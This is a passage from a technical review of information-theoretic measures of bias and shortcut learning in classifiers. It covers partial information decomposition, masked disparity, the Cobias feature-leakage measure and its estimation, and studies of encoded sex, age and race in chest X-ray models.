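The minimum is over all joint distributions $Q$ that have the same joint distribution of $Z$ and $A$, and of $Z$ and $B$, as the data. These two distributions determine how well $A$ or $B$ alone predicts $Z$, while the dependence between $A$ and $B$ can vary until no synergy remains. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews competing measures and their properties. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) distinguishes the parts of the decomposition by which mutual information terms include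 them. Synergy, for example, is part of the joint information but not of the information from either source alone.

### A dependence that neither kind of leakage detects

Let $G$ be a fair coin that is independent of both $Z$ and $Y$, and let the prediction be

$$\hat{Y}=Z\oplus G.$$

The prediction is 1 half the time whatever the values of $Z$ and $Y$, so marginal and conditional leakage are both zero. Yet changing $Z$ while holding the coin $G$ fixed flips every decision. The information about $Z$ is a synergy between the prediction and the coin, so it appears only after conditioning on $G$, which gives $I(\hat{Y};Z|G)=1$ bit. Dutta and colleagues say that $G$ masks the influence of $Z$.

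This predictor is only 50 percent accurate, so nobody would deploy it. But an accurate model can do the same thing on some of its inputs. The earlier bird classifier did so on blurred pictures, where the direction the bird faced was the mask.

Whether masking is unfair depends on what $G$ is. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, an advertiser shows expensive housing to white people with high incomes and to black people with low incomes, for whom it is mostly irrelevant. The advertisement reaches half of each group, but no black person with a high income sees it. If $G$ is instead a coin toss, the distribution of $Z$ and $\hat{Y}$ is the same, but the formula now randomises race and can prevent discrimination by whoever receives the output.

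Conditioning on income would reveal the masked influence of $Z$ in the advertiser example. In general, Dutta and colleagues prove that some influence of $Z$ is masked if and only if conditioning on some function of the hidden causes $U$ raises the information between the prediction and $Z$ above its marginal value. The function must involve only causes that $Z$ doesn't affect. In the third hiring case, conditioning on the biased coding score also raises the information, even though no influence of $Z$ is masked.

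Another criterion, justifiable fairness, checks the dependence given every set of features that includes the permitted ones. It detects more masks, but it can miss one when a single feature contains both $Z$ and the mask, for example in different digits of a postcode. Conditioning on the whole postcode fixes the prediction, so no dependence remains.

### Six properties and an impossibility theorem

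Dutta and colleagues list six properties that a measure of non-exempt disparity should have. The table shows which of them hold for the conditional measure $I(\hat{Y};Z|X_c)$ and for unique information, $Uni(Z:\hat{Y}\setminus X_c)$.

| Property | Conditional measure | Unique information |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Zero if changing $Z$ never changes the prediction | No | Yes |
| 2. Positive if the prediction has unique information about $Z$ | Yes | Yes |
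| 3. Detects non-exempt masked disparity | Only if the mask comes from permitted features | No |
| 4. Equals total disparity if no feature is permitted | No | No |
| 5. Never rises when another feature becomes permitted | No | Yes |
| 6. Zero if every feature is permitted | Yes | Yes |

The conditional measure thus fully satisfies only the second and sixth properties. In the earlier paper, which listed four properties, it satisfied all but the one about zero influence. The result changed mainly because Dutta and colleagues revised their view of masking. They first treated masks from general features as harmless, like coin tosses, but in the longer paper they count them as disparity too.

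The second half of Property 3 requires a score of zero when $Z$ influences the prediction only through the permitted features and no hidden cause affects both those features and the prediction by separate routes.

Their own measure has all six properties:

$$M=\min_{U_a,U_b} Uni\big((Z,U_a):(\hat{Y},U_b)\setminus X_c\big)$$

The measure divides the hidden causes into two sets, $U_a$ and $U_b$, and takes the minimum over all possible divisions. Placing a cause in $U_b$, alongside the prediction, can undo that cause's masking. In the XOR case, the prediction and the mask together determine $Z$. Taking the minimum prevents the measure from counting disparity that a permitted feature already explains.

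The next table gives values in bits for their six main examples, where $Z$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are again fair bits.

| Permitted $X_c$ | Other features | Prediction | $I(\hat{Y};Z)$ | $I(\hat{Y};Z\mid X_c)$ | Unique | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z+U_1$ | $U_2$ | $Z+U_1+U_2$ | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $U_1$ | $Z+U_2$ | $Z+U_1+U_2$ | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.311 | 1 |
| $Z+U_1$ | $U_1$ | $U_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
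| $U_1$ | $Z$ | $Z\oplus U_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| none | $Z$, $U_1$ | $Z\oplus U_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $Z+U_1$ | $U_1$ | $Z$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The fourth and fifth rows describe the same model. Permitting $U_1$ raises the conditional measure from 0 to 1 bit, although adding an exemption should not increase non-exempt disparity. In the last row, the model subtracts ability from the biased coding test score, which leaves the applicant's sex. Sex reaches the prediction only through the permitted test, so a rule that excuses causal paths through permitted features would excuse the whole disparity. Dutta and colleagues object that the test alone reveals only half a bit about sex, and that the model needs the other feature to extract the rest.

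The drawback of $M$ is that computing it requires the true causal model. An observational measure, by contrast, uses only the distribution of the recorded variables. Dutta and colleagues prove that no observational measure has all six properties, with a pair of cases that produce identical data:

| | No disparity | Masked disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted feature $X_c$ | $Z\oplus U$ | $U$ |
| General feature $X_g$ | $Z$ | $Z$ |
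| Prediction $X_c\oplus X_g$ | $U$ | $Z\oplus U$ |

In both cases, $Z$ and $X_c$ are independent fair bits, $X_g$ equals $Z$, and the prediction is the XOR of $X_c$ and $X_g$, so an observational measure must give both cases the same score. But in the first case, changing $Z$ changes both features and not the prediction, so property 1 requires a score of zero. In the second case, changing $Z$ flips the prediction, so property 3 requires a positive score. The conditional measure is 1 bit and unique information is zero in both cases.

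Testing the model on altered inputs would not distinguish the two cases, because the model is the same function in both and changing $X_g$ alone always flips its answer. The cases differ in whether a change in $Z$ would also have changed the permitted feature, which depends on how the applicants' data were generated.

### Training with permitted features

Dutta and colleagues also tested the conditional measure as a training penalty in a simulated advertising task. The model uses a writing score, browsing history and geographical proximity to decide who sees an advertisement for an editing job. The first two tend to be higher for native English speakers. Only the writing score is a permitted feature. In the table, the weights are scaled so that the model shows the advertisement when the weighted sum of the features is at least 1.

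| Penalty and its strength | Writing | Browsing | Proximity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 98.5% |
| Marginal leakage, 4 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 3.76 | 81.1% |
| Marginal leakage, 10 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 13.9 | 70.2% |
| Leakage given writing, 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.91 | 89.6% |
| Leakage given writing, 10 | 2.05 | 0.02 | 2.57 | 80.8% |

The marginal penalty made proximity dominate the decision, although proximity has little to do with editing. The conditional penalty nearly eliminated the influence of browsing history and gave more weight to writing. Accuracy fell in both cases, but the labels depended on browsing history, so any model that stopped using it would inevitably lose some accuracy.

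The longer paper repeats the task with neural networks. A penalty on leakage given the label barely changed non-exempt disparity, even at high strength, because conditioning on the biased labels excused it. The penalty based on permitted features reduced the disparity when a permitted feature masked it, but when a general feature masked it, the researchers had to add that feature to the conditioning set. In a scenario with unbiased labels, the same penalty responded to a false alarm, considerably lowering accuracy and slightly increasing the actual non-exempt disparity.

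### Decomposing a dataset before training

The same decomposition can describe a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. The label is then the target, and the core features and the shortcut are the two sources. Halder, Hamman and colleagues build on their 2024 analysis of Waterbirds in *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2025). *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) applies the same four-way split to language models.

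In the 2024 experiments, balancing the groups lowered the unique information in the Waterbirds backgrounds, and so did changing the backgrounds themselves. When the researchers pasted the birds onto backgrounds that were half land and half water, the estimate fell from 0.167 to 0.00007, and worst-group accuracy rose from 29.8 to 93.0 percent.

Comparisons between datasets were much less informative. In Dominoes, each picture shows a handwritten digit above a car or a truck, and the digit is the shortcut. One version had about as much unique information in the shortcut as Waterbirds did, 0.173, but its worst-group accuracy was 90.7 percent. Another had more than three times as much, 0.562, and still reached 79.8 percent. We therefore can't use unique information to predict which of two datasets will give a network lower worst-group accuracy, perhaps because it doesn't account for how easily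 the network can learn the intended task.

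## Information a model encodes and information it uses

By the data-processing inequality, a model's features leak at least as much about the background as its predictions do: $I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)\le I(F;Z|Y)$. The two numbers can differ widely for the same model. To see by how much, we can apply the chain rule within each label and split the information that features and prediction jointly carry about the background in two ways:

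$$I(F;Z|Y)+I(\hat{Y};Z|F,Y)=I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)+I(F;Z|\hat{Y},Y)$$

The model computes its prediction from the features alone, so the prediction adds nothing for someone who already knows the features. The second term on the left is therefore zero, which leaves

$$I(F;Z|Y)=I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)+I(F;Z|\hat{Y},Y).$$

The last term can't be negative, which proves the inequality. It equals the difference between the two measures. It is how much the features still reveal about the background to someone who knows both the type of bird and the model's answer.

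Suppose a network's features encode both the bird and the background perfectly, and the two agree 90 percent of the time. The features then leak 0.469 bits, the maximum possible on these data, regardless of how the last layer uses them.

| Last layer | Leakage in features | Leakage in predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the bird | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Wrong on 40% of mismatched pictures, otherwise right | 0.469 | 0.145 | 0.324 |
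| Uses only the background | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

All three models have the same Cobias, although the first is always right and the third is wrong on every mismatched picture.

The difference is not exactly the amount of unused information, because a model can use information without leaking it in its predictions. The earlier classifier, which combined the background with the bird's direction on blurred pictures, had no leakage in its predictions, but changing the background would have reversed some of its answers.

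Many models also have a step between features and decision. They compute a score, such as the probability of a disease, and compare it with a threshold. The same inequality applies at each step:

$$I(\text{decision};Z|Y)\le I(\text{score};Z|Y)\le I(F;Z|Y)$$

Moving the threshold can change how much information the decisions leak without changing the scores or features. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that decisions can therefore satisfy separation at one threshold even when the groups' features differ within a label.

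### Two readings of the same experiment

In the frozen-feature experiment on CelebA, Seo and colleagues refitted only the last layer on resampled data. Worst-group accuracy rose by 19 points, and unbiased accuracy, the plain average over the four groups, rose by 8. Cobias could not have changed, since the features were the same.

They found a similar pattern with Group DRO, a training method proposed by Sagawa and colleagues that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The first three tasks in the table use CelebA, with sex as the shortcut variable.

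| Task | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, Group DRO | Cobias, ordinary training | Cobias, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 53.2% | 77.6% | 0.435 | 0.409 |
| Pale skin | 59.6% | 84.6% | 0.387 | 0.346 |
| Smiling | 88.6% | 89.6% | 0.126 | 0.130 |
| Waterbirds | 52.3% | 72.4% | 0.482 | 0.376 |

For hair colour, accuracy in the worst group rose by 24 points while Cobias fell by only 6 percent. Seo and colleagues suggest that Group DRO may adjust the weights in the last layer instead of learning less biased features. They conclude that measures based on accuracy or predictions can miss bias that remains in the features.

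The same facts also support the opposite reading, that the predictions improved because the classifier improved, and that Cobias did not reflect the improvement. If a new last layer is enough to fix the worst group, then the features already contained what the model needed to recognise blond men, and the old last layer weighted them badly. Cobias can even rank models in the opposite order to worst-group accuracy. A network trained with Seo and colleagues' own penalty had a Cobias of 0.111, far lower than the Group DRO network's, but its accuracy in the worst group was only 67.4 percent.

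The frozen-feature experiment doesn't fully show where the reliance on sex was, because the resampling balanced hair colour but not the combinations of hair colour and sex. A last layer that predicts "blond" more often for everyone would do better on blond men even if it gave sex the same weight as before. The Group DRO result is a little more informative, because the equal-opportunity difference, which compares the true positive rates of the sexes, fell from 0.48 to 0.17. But a general shift towards predicting "blond" could account for some of that drop too.

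Kirichenko and colleagues established last-layer retraining as a standalone method in 2022. It keeps the feature extractor and fits a new last layer to held-out data in which the groups are balanced. This requires group labels, which Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) try to do without in *ShortcutProbe*. They look for images from different classes for which the model predicts the same label, assuming that something irrelevant to the class explains the shared prediction. They then learn a small set of directions in feature space that is enough to reproduce those predictions, and retrain the last layer so that these directions no longer predict the label. They report that this makes models more robust on a range of datasets. Both methods leave the features unchanged, so Cobias would not register any of the improvement.

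### Reading sex from biased and balanced models

A more direct test is to train one network on biased data and another on balanced data, then compare the information in their features. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) did this with CelebA, chest X-rays and brain scans in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. In their biased CelebA training set, 9,950 of the 10,000 pictures showed a blond woman or a man who wasn't blond, and the other 50 showed a blond man or a woman who wasn't blond. The chest X-rays had the same skew between sex and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

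The probe is a logistic regression trained to predict sex from each network's features. The table gives its area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman.

| Data and network | AUC after biased training | AUC after balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| CelebA, Inception-v3 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
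| Chest X-rays, ResNet-50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Chest X-rays, Inception-v3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Brain scans, ResNet-50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

On CelebA, the biased ResNet-50 classified only 20.8 percent of its worst group correctly. The balanced one did far better, but sex was almost equally easy to recover from the features of both. Achara and colleagues conclude that leakage from features does not reliably indicate reliance on a shortcut. The X-ray results for Inception-v3 are a partial exception, since balanced training made sex noticeably harder to recover.

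These probes measure marginal leakage, but the result also applies to Cobias because the test set has equal numbers of men and women within each label. On such data, conditional leakage is at least as large as marginal leakage. An AUC of 0.982 implies at least 0.55 bits of information about sex, and 0.972 implies at least 0.48 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit. A network that has largely stopped relying on sex can therefore still have a high Cobias.

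A method called OSCAR comes closer to measuring what information a model uses by comparing which image regions affect the outputs of different networks. It divides the images into regions and ranks them by their contribution to a network's output, once each for the network under test, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict sex. The score is the partial correlation between the rankings for the tested network and the sex predictor, controlling for the balanced network's ranking. For the biased ResNet-50 on CelebA it was 0.96. As the number of blond men and dark-haired women in the training data increased, the correlation fell and eventually became negative, while the probe's AUC barely changed. Two networks can use the same part of a face for different reasons, so the correlation is evidence, but not proof, that they use the same cues.

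Achara and colleagues also used the regions to repair the biased network without retraining it. They gave less weight to regions associated with sex, and more to those associated with the task, just before the network averages its features over the image. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 20.8 to 74.8 percent, but averaged only 21.1 percent when the weights were randomly shuffled. These results support the view that the biased network had already learned to recognise hair. On chest X-rays, where signs of sex are spread across the image, the same repair raised worst-group accuracy only from 25.9 to 30.3 percent for ResNet-50 and slightly lowered it for Inception-v3.

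### Chest X-rays and the fairness gap

The distinction matters most in medical imaging, where networks can read sex, age and race from images even when doctors can't see how. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) noted that it was unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, make the strongest case that encoding matters. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, and measured how well a probe could recover each patient's group from the features. Models that encoded more group information had larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising healthy X-rays, 0.71 for race in detecting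 pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung.

Yang and colleagues also tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals, in 42 combinations of dataset, disease and attribute. Choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap in Boston did not work especially well elsewhere. Choosing the model whose features revealed least about the group gave smaller gaps on average. This is a practical reason to measure features even when only the predictions matter, since features seem to help predict how fair a model will be on new data. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, though, a model may encode an attribute without using it, and differences in training settings between the models could have affected both encoding and fairness.

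Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how strongly a model encodes age by adding a second output that predicts age and using its training signal to strengthen or weaken the age information in the features. They trained 125 models across the range to test whether fairness changed with encoding. For pleural effusion, the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness was weak on the original data (0.22) and strong when they had exaggerated the link between age and disease (0.67). There was no significant correlation on data without that link. When they applied the test to race and an enlarged heart, the correlation was 0.47.

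But the amount of encoding was a poor indicator of fairness across models trained on different data. Among models whose features predicted age to within about nine years, performance varied by 1.6 percent per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by 47 percent in those trained on the exaggerated data. A skin model encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but varying the encoding had no significant effect on this disparity, so something other than a shortcut was presumably responsible.

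In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared how well 24 patient attributes can be read from a model's features with how much a classifier uses them. They fitted new classifiers to the frozen features of foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use. To measure use, they subtracted the part of the features that an attribute predicts linearly, refitted the classifier and recorded how much its AUC fell. Sex was the easiest attribute to read, with an encoding AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Race had an encoding AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop of any attribute, 0.018.

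The strength of an attribute's association with the disease explained about half of the variation in these losses, and encoding strength explained almost nothing more. Kim and colleagues therefore treat encoding as an upper bound on how much an attribute contributes to the prediction, much as the data-processing inequality suggests.

Their measure probably understates how much the model uses an attribute. After the linear removal, a small neural network could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. Achara and colleagues tried a similar removal on their biased networks and found that the predictions hardly changed, even though those networks almost certainly relied on sex, judging by their worst-group accuracy. So if removing one linear direction doesn't change a model's predictions, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the attribute. However, Kim and colleagues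 repeated the test with a non-linear method on five attributes, and sex and race again had the lowest values, at about a fifth of the figure for heart failure.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues found that among models trained on the same data, those that encode an attribute more strongly tend to be less fair, and Brown and colleagues confirmed this for some diseases. Encoding strength is no longer a good guide to fairness when the data or the attribute changes, because a model gains from using an attribute only if that attribute is associated with the label.

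Parikh and colleagues also compared models trained on the same data. They removed half of the women with the disease from CheXpert, a Stanford collection of X-rays, to make sex a useful cue. After ordinary training, a probe could recover sex within each label with an AUC of 0.98, and the separation gap was 0.10 for fluid in the lungs and 0.09 for an enlarged heart. Aligning the features of men and women within each label cut the probe's AUC to about 0.6 and the gaps to 0.02 and 0.01. Diagnostic AUC fell by only 0.01, so most of the encoding had been unnecessary for the diagnosis.

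### Gaps that arise at the threshold

Some fairness gaps may have little to do with what a particular network has learned to encode. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, fitted 117 chest X-ray classifiers to the frozen features of nine public networks and gave each classifier one threshold for all patients. At the two hospitals that recorded race, no classifier showed a significant race difference in AUC, which measures how well the scores rank sick patients above healthy ones. But false positive rates differed significantly between races in 107 classifiers at one hospital, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays, and in 54 at the other, by a median of 6.

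If one group's scores are higher overall, a shared threshold produces more false alarms in that group, and usually more correct detections too, even if the model ranks cases equally well within each group. The pattern also appeared with networks trained on racially balanced data and with a network whose weights were random. Lotfinia and colleagues did not measure whether the networks encoded race, and even random features can carry information about it, so they haven't shown that encoding is irrelevant. They suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model.

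Lotfinia and colleagues' results also cast doubt on a comparison by Kim and colleagues, who report an average race gap in AUC of 0.069. The gap barely changed when they removed race from the features, and they take this as evidence that it has another source. The gap is the difference between the best and worst of four racial groups, and because small samples vary, it would be positive even if all groups did equally well. In the same Boston data, Lotfinia and colleagues found a median gap of 0.060 and estimated that chance alone would produce 0.046. By that estimate, most of the gap is sampling error, which removing race from the features wouldn't reduce.

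### What later users can do with the features

If a hospital uses only a model's decisions, their conditional leakage describes how differently the model treats patients with the same diagnosis. Cobias becomes more relevant when other people will build on the features. The developer of a foundation model doesn't know what last layers others will fit, and someone may fit one to data in which the shortcut works well. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) explains that a model that can tell groups apart can learn a separate rule for each, including a bad rule for a group with biased labels. In the eleven combinations of medical dataset and attribute that the primer examines, the AUC for telling groups apart ranged from 0.642 to 0.986, so the opportunity to learn separate rules varies a good deal.

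A Cobias of zero protects only later models that predict the same label. Suppose a network's features record only the type of bird, so Cobias is zero. Someone then uses them to predict whether a photograph was taken in the morning, which is unrelated to bird or background. Within each value of this new label, the features carry 0.531 bits about the background, because birds and backgrounds are still correlated. A guarantee for every later decision has to limit the marginal leakage $I(F;Z)$, as Gupta and colleagues' bound on the parity gap does, and that would also limit how much information the features can carry about the bird.

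Shared features also raise privacy concerns, but encoding strength may be a poor guide to which patients are at risk. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) examines three networks whose features revealed sex in CheXpert with AUCs between 0.89 and 1.00. Within each network, how strongly the features encoded a patient's age, race or sex did not predict that patient's privacy risk. The three networks ranked in the same order for encoding as for overall leakage, but three are too few to establish a trend.

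## Estimating the measure and training models to reduce it

The examples so far used known probabilities, but for a real network we have to estimate $I(F;Z|Y)$ from a few thousand pictures. Simple counting fails for features because a feature vector consists of hundreds of continuous numbers, so in practice no two pictures share one. Each vector then identifies a single picture and therefore its background, so counting gives the maximum value, $H(Z|Y)$, for every network, even one whose features have nothing to do with the background. On a balanced test set, this maximum is 0.693 nats.

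An estimator therefore has to treat similar feature vectors alike. Seo and colleagues train a second neural network to do this, using a method that Belghazi and colleagues published in 2018.

### A lower bound that a network can learn

The method relies on the Donsker–Varadhan bound. For any function $T$ that assigns a score to a pair of values,

$$I(A;B)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{real pairs}}\big[T(a,b)\big]-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}\big[e^{T(a,b)}\big].$$

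Real pairs take $a$ and $b$ from the same picture, while shuffled pairs take them from different pictures, which removes any dependence between $a$ and $b$. The bound is high when $T$ gives high scores to real pairs and low scores to shuffled ones.

The label and background in the running example make a simple test because their mutual information is known to be 0.368 nats. They match in 90 percent of real pairs and half of shuffled pairs.

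| Score for a match | Score for a mismatch | Lower bound, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.280 |
| 1.1 | −1.1 | 0.368 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.275 |

The third row has the best possible scores and gives the true value. Worse scores give a lower value, and a function that doesn't distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones gives zero. The estimate of $I(F;Z)$ uses a network as $T$. The network takes a feature vector and a background as input, and training adjusts its weights to raise the bound.

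The inequality holds for averages over the whole population. On a finite sample, a large enough network could memorise which background belongs to which picture and give the same inflated answer as counting. The estimate is therefore a reliable lower bound only when it is computed on pictures that the estimator hasn't trained on.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves more generally that no method that works for every distribution can guarantee, with high confidence, a lower bound much above $\log N$ from $N$ samples. This is a serious obstacle when the true mutual information is large, as it can be between two images. It matters much less here because a binary shortcut variable has at most 0.693 nats of entropy, and $\log N$ is already 4.6 with 100 samples. The bigger difficulty for Cobias is how its estimator is constructed.

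### Subtracting one bound from another

Seo and colleagues compute Cobias as $I(F;Z,Y)-I(F;Y)$ and estimate each term with its own network. Each estimate is a lower bound, but their difference isn't a bound, because underestimating the second term makes the result too large. Suppose a network's features encode both bird and background perfectly, and bird and background agree 90 percent of the time. The first row of the table gives the true values in bits, and the other rows show what imperfect estimators might produce.

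| $I(F;Z,Y)$ | $I(F;Y)$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.469 | 1.000 | 0.469 |
| 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | −0.03 |

The value in the second row exceeds the ceiling of 0.469 bits, and the last value is negative, which a conditional mutual information cannot be. Seo and colleagues' tables list Cobias to three decimal places without error ranges, so small differences between models may mean little.

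For training, they avoid the subtraction by using a different quantity:

$$I(F,Y;Z)=I(F;Z|Y)+I(Y;Z)$$

The last term depends only on the data, so whatever change to the features lowers the left side also lowers Cobias by the same amount. One estimator network is enough. The full objective is

$$\min_{\text{model}}\;\max_{\text{estimator}}\;\;\text{classification loss}+\beta\, I_{\text{est}}(F,Y;Z),$$

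where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Seo and colleagues alternate between updating the model and updating the estimator.

The same trick would also improve the measurement. The label and background are both discrete, so counting gives $I(Y;Z)$ quite accurately, and subtracting it from a lower bound on $I(F,Y;Z)$ gives a lower bound on Cobias. An ordinary classifier can also provide a lower bound. If it predicts the background from the features and the label with an average log loss of $\ell$, then $I(F;Z|Y)\ge H(Z|Y)-\ell$. In the running example, a loss of 0.2 bits would mean that Cobias is at least 0.269 bits.

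### Lowering the estimate without lowering the leakage

A lower bound can show that a model leaks information, but minimising it is risky. Training can reduce the penalty either by removing the background from the features or by encoding it in a form the estimator can't detect.

Suppose two features, $a$ and $b$, each take the values $+1$ and $-1$, and their product is $+1$ for water backgrounds and $-1$ for land. If each feature alone is unrelated to the background, an estimator that only adds separate scores for $a$ and $b$ detects no dependence. But the two features together determine the background, and a later layer could recover it by multiplying them. Even an estimator that is flexible enough in principle may lag behind the features, because they keep changing while it trains.

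Xu, like Monnier and colleagues, gives underestimation as a reason to avoid learned bounds. A sensible check for it is to freeze the trained model and fit a new, larger estimator from scratch. Seo and colleagues' main evidence for cleaner features is Cobias itself, which comes from the same kind of estimator as the penalty. They also plot the features of blond people in two dimensions, where men and women form visible clusters after ordinary training but mix after training with the penalty. The plot supports their claim, although two dimensions can't show everything that hundreds of features encode.

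### What the Cobias penalty achieved

Worst-group accuracy is a more independent test, since the penalty doesn't optimise it directly. Seo and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, for 50 epochs with $\beta=5$. They resampled the data by class size for every method, including the ordinary baseline. They tested the penalty and label noise, which randomly changes some training labels, and also added each to Group DRO.

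| Training | Hair colour: Cobias | Hair colour: worst group | Waterbirds: Cobias | Waterbirds: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.435 | 53.2% | 0.482 | 52.3% |
| Ordinary + label noise | 0.286 | 66.9% | 0.413 | 58.2% |
| Ordinary + Cobias penalty | 0.111 | 67.4% | 0.107 | 72.2% |
| Group DRO | 0.409 | 77.6% | 0.376 | 72.4% |
| Group DRO + label noise | 0.270 | 84.0% | 0.348 | 70.6% |
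| Group DRO + Cobias penalty | 0.045 | 85.4% | 0.098 | 76.9% |

The penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points for hair colour and 20 on Waterbirds. Average accuracy fell from 95.1 to 94.5 percent for hair colour and rose from 83.6 to 88.4 percent on Waterbirds. Group DRO alone did better than the penalty for hair colour and about as well on Waterbirds, but left most of the leakage in place. Using both gave the best results, which makes sense if the penalty mainly changes the features and Group DRO mainly changes how the last layer uses them.

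The gains were smaller on other tasks. The smiling task had little shortcut to remove, and worst-group accuracy rose only from 88.6 to 89.0 percent. For pale skin, the penalty reduced Cobias to 0.066 and raised worst-group accuracy from 59.6 to 68.7 percent. Label noise left Cobias higher, at 0.192, but reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 percent.

Varying the strength of the penalty for hair colour gives a similar picture:

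| Penalty weight $\beta$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobias | 0.435 | 0.202 | 0.183 | 0.111 | 0.046 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 53.2% | 58.3% | 62.1% | 67.4% | 65.6% |
| Average accuracy over the four groups | 84.1% | 84.7% | 87.2% | 88.1% | 87.3% |

The first increase in the penalty more than halves Cobias but improves the worst group by only 5 points. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 halves Cobias again, but accuracy falls a little, possibly because a strong penalty also removes features the task needs. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) show in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* that similar methods can suppress causal features along with spurious ones.

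Seo and colleagues also compared penalising the features with penalising the predictions. For hair colour, the prediction penalty gave a Cobias of 0.219 and 62.7 percent accuracy in the worst group, both worse than with the feature penalty. For pale skin it reached 60.8 percent, barely above ordinary training. The feature penalty's advantage is unsurprising, since it also limits what the predictions leak. But the same weight may not make both penalties equally strong, so it would be fairer to tune each weight separately.

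The penalty produced its largest gains when the test data also differed from the training data in another way. With older people in the training pictures and young people in the test pictures, ordinary training classified 43.5 percent of the worst group correctly. The penalty raised that to 79.7 percent, compared with 68.1 percent for Group DRO. With slim people in the training pictures and chubby people in the test pictures, the penalty raised accuracy on the worst group from 29.5 to 54.2 percent, but Group DRO reached 67.6 percent.

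### Label noise

The penalty can be computed only if the sex of everyone in the training pictures is known. Label noise can be applied without this information, by replacing a fraction $\rho$ of the class labels in each batch with randomly chosen wrong ones. Seo and colleagues set $\rho$ to 20 percent on CelebA and 10 percent on Waterbirds.

They explain this by arguing that noise weakens a spurious correlation more than it weakens the true relationship. As evidence, they compare how much the noisy label $\tilde{Y}$ reveals about sex ($Z$) with how much it reveals about the true label ($Y$). For hair colour, the ratio $I(Z;\tilde{Y})/I(Y;\tilde{Y})$ is 0.187 without noise, and they report that it falls as noise increases.

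Label noise does not always lower the ratio. In the running example, the ratio without noise is $0.531/1=0.531$. With 20 percent noise, the label and its noisy version share 0.278 bits, and the background and the noisy label share 0.173 bits. Both numbers fall, but the ratio rises to 0.62. Label noise may therefore help for some other reason. The networks in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments memorised the rare pictures, and noise could make this harder because the changed labels are different in every batch.

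Too much noise lowers worst-group accuracy. For hair colour, it was 65.7 percent at a noise rate of 0.1, 66.9 percent at 0.2 and 60.6 percent at 0.4, even though Cobias fell at every step. Choosing the best rate by worst-group accuracy still requires a validation set with shortcut labels.

### Counting predictions

Leakage is much easier to estimate from predictions than from features. If the prediction, label and shortcut are all categorical, the number of examples in each combination gives the leakage directly, without a second network. Xu builds a penalty this way, as do Monnier and colleagues.

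Counting hard decisions would not work in training, because a small change to the weights usually leaves every decision the same and so provides no gradient. Both methods count probabilities instead. Xu's version has three steps:

1. Split the batch by true label.
2. Within each label, average the model's predicted probabilities separately for each value of $Z$.
3. Measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each of these averages from the average for the whole label, then take the average of the divergences, weighted by group size.

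The result is the conditional leakage of a model that picks its answer at random according to its probabilities, which can differ from the leakage of the model's actual decisions. Suppose a model gives every picture of a waterbird on land a 0.6 probability of "waterbird". For waterbirds on water, it gives 60 percent of the pictures a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0. Both averages are 0.6, so the penalty is zero. But if the model answers "waterbird" whenever the probability is above 0.5, it gets every waterbird on land right and only 60 percent of those on water.

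The penalty can also be positive when the thresholded predictions don't depend on the background. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to every waterbird on water and 0.7 to every waterbird on land, thresholding at one half gives the same answer for all of them. Xu found that several competing methods on CelebA looked fair after thresholding while their probabilities still depended on sex.

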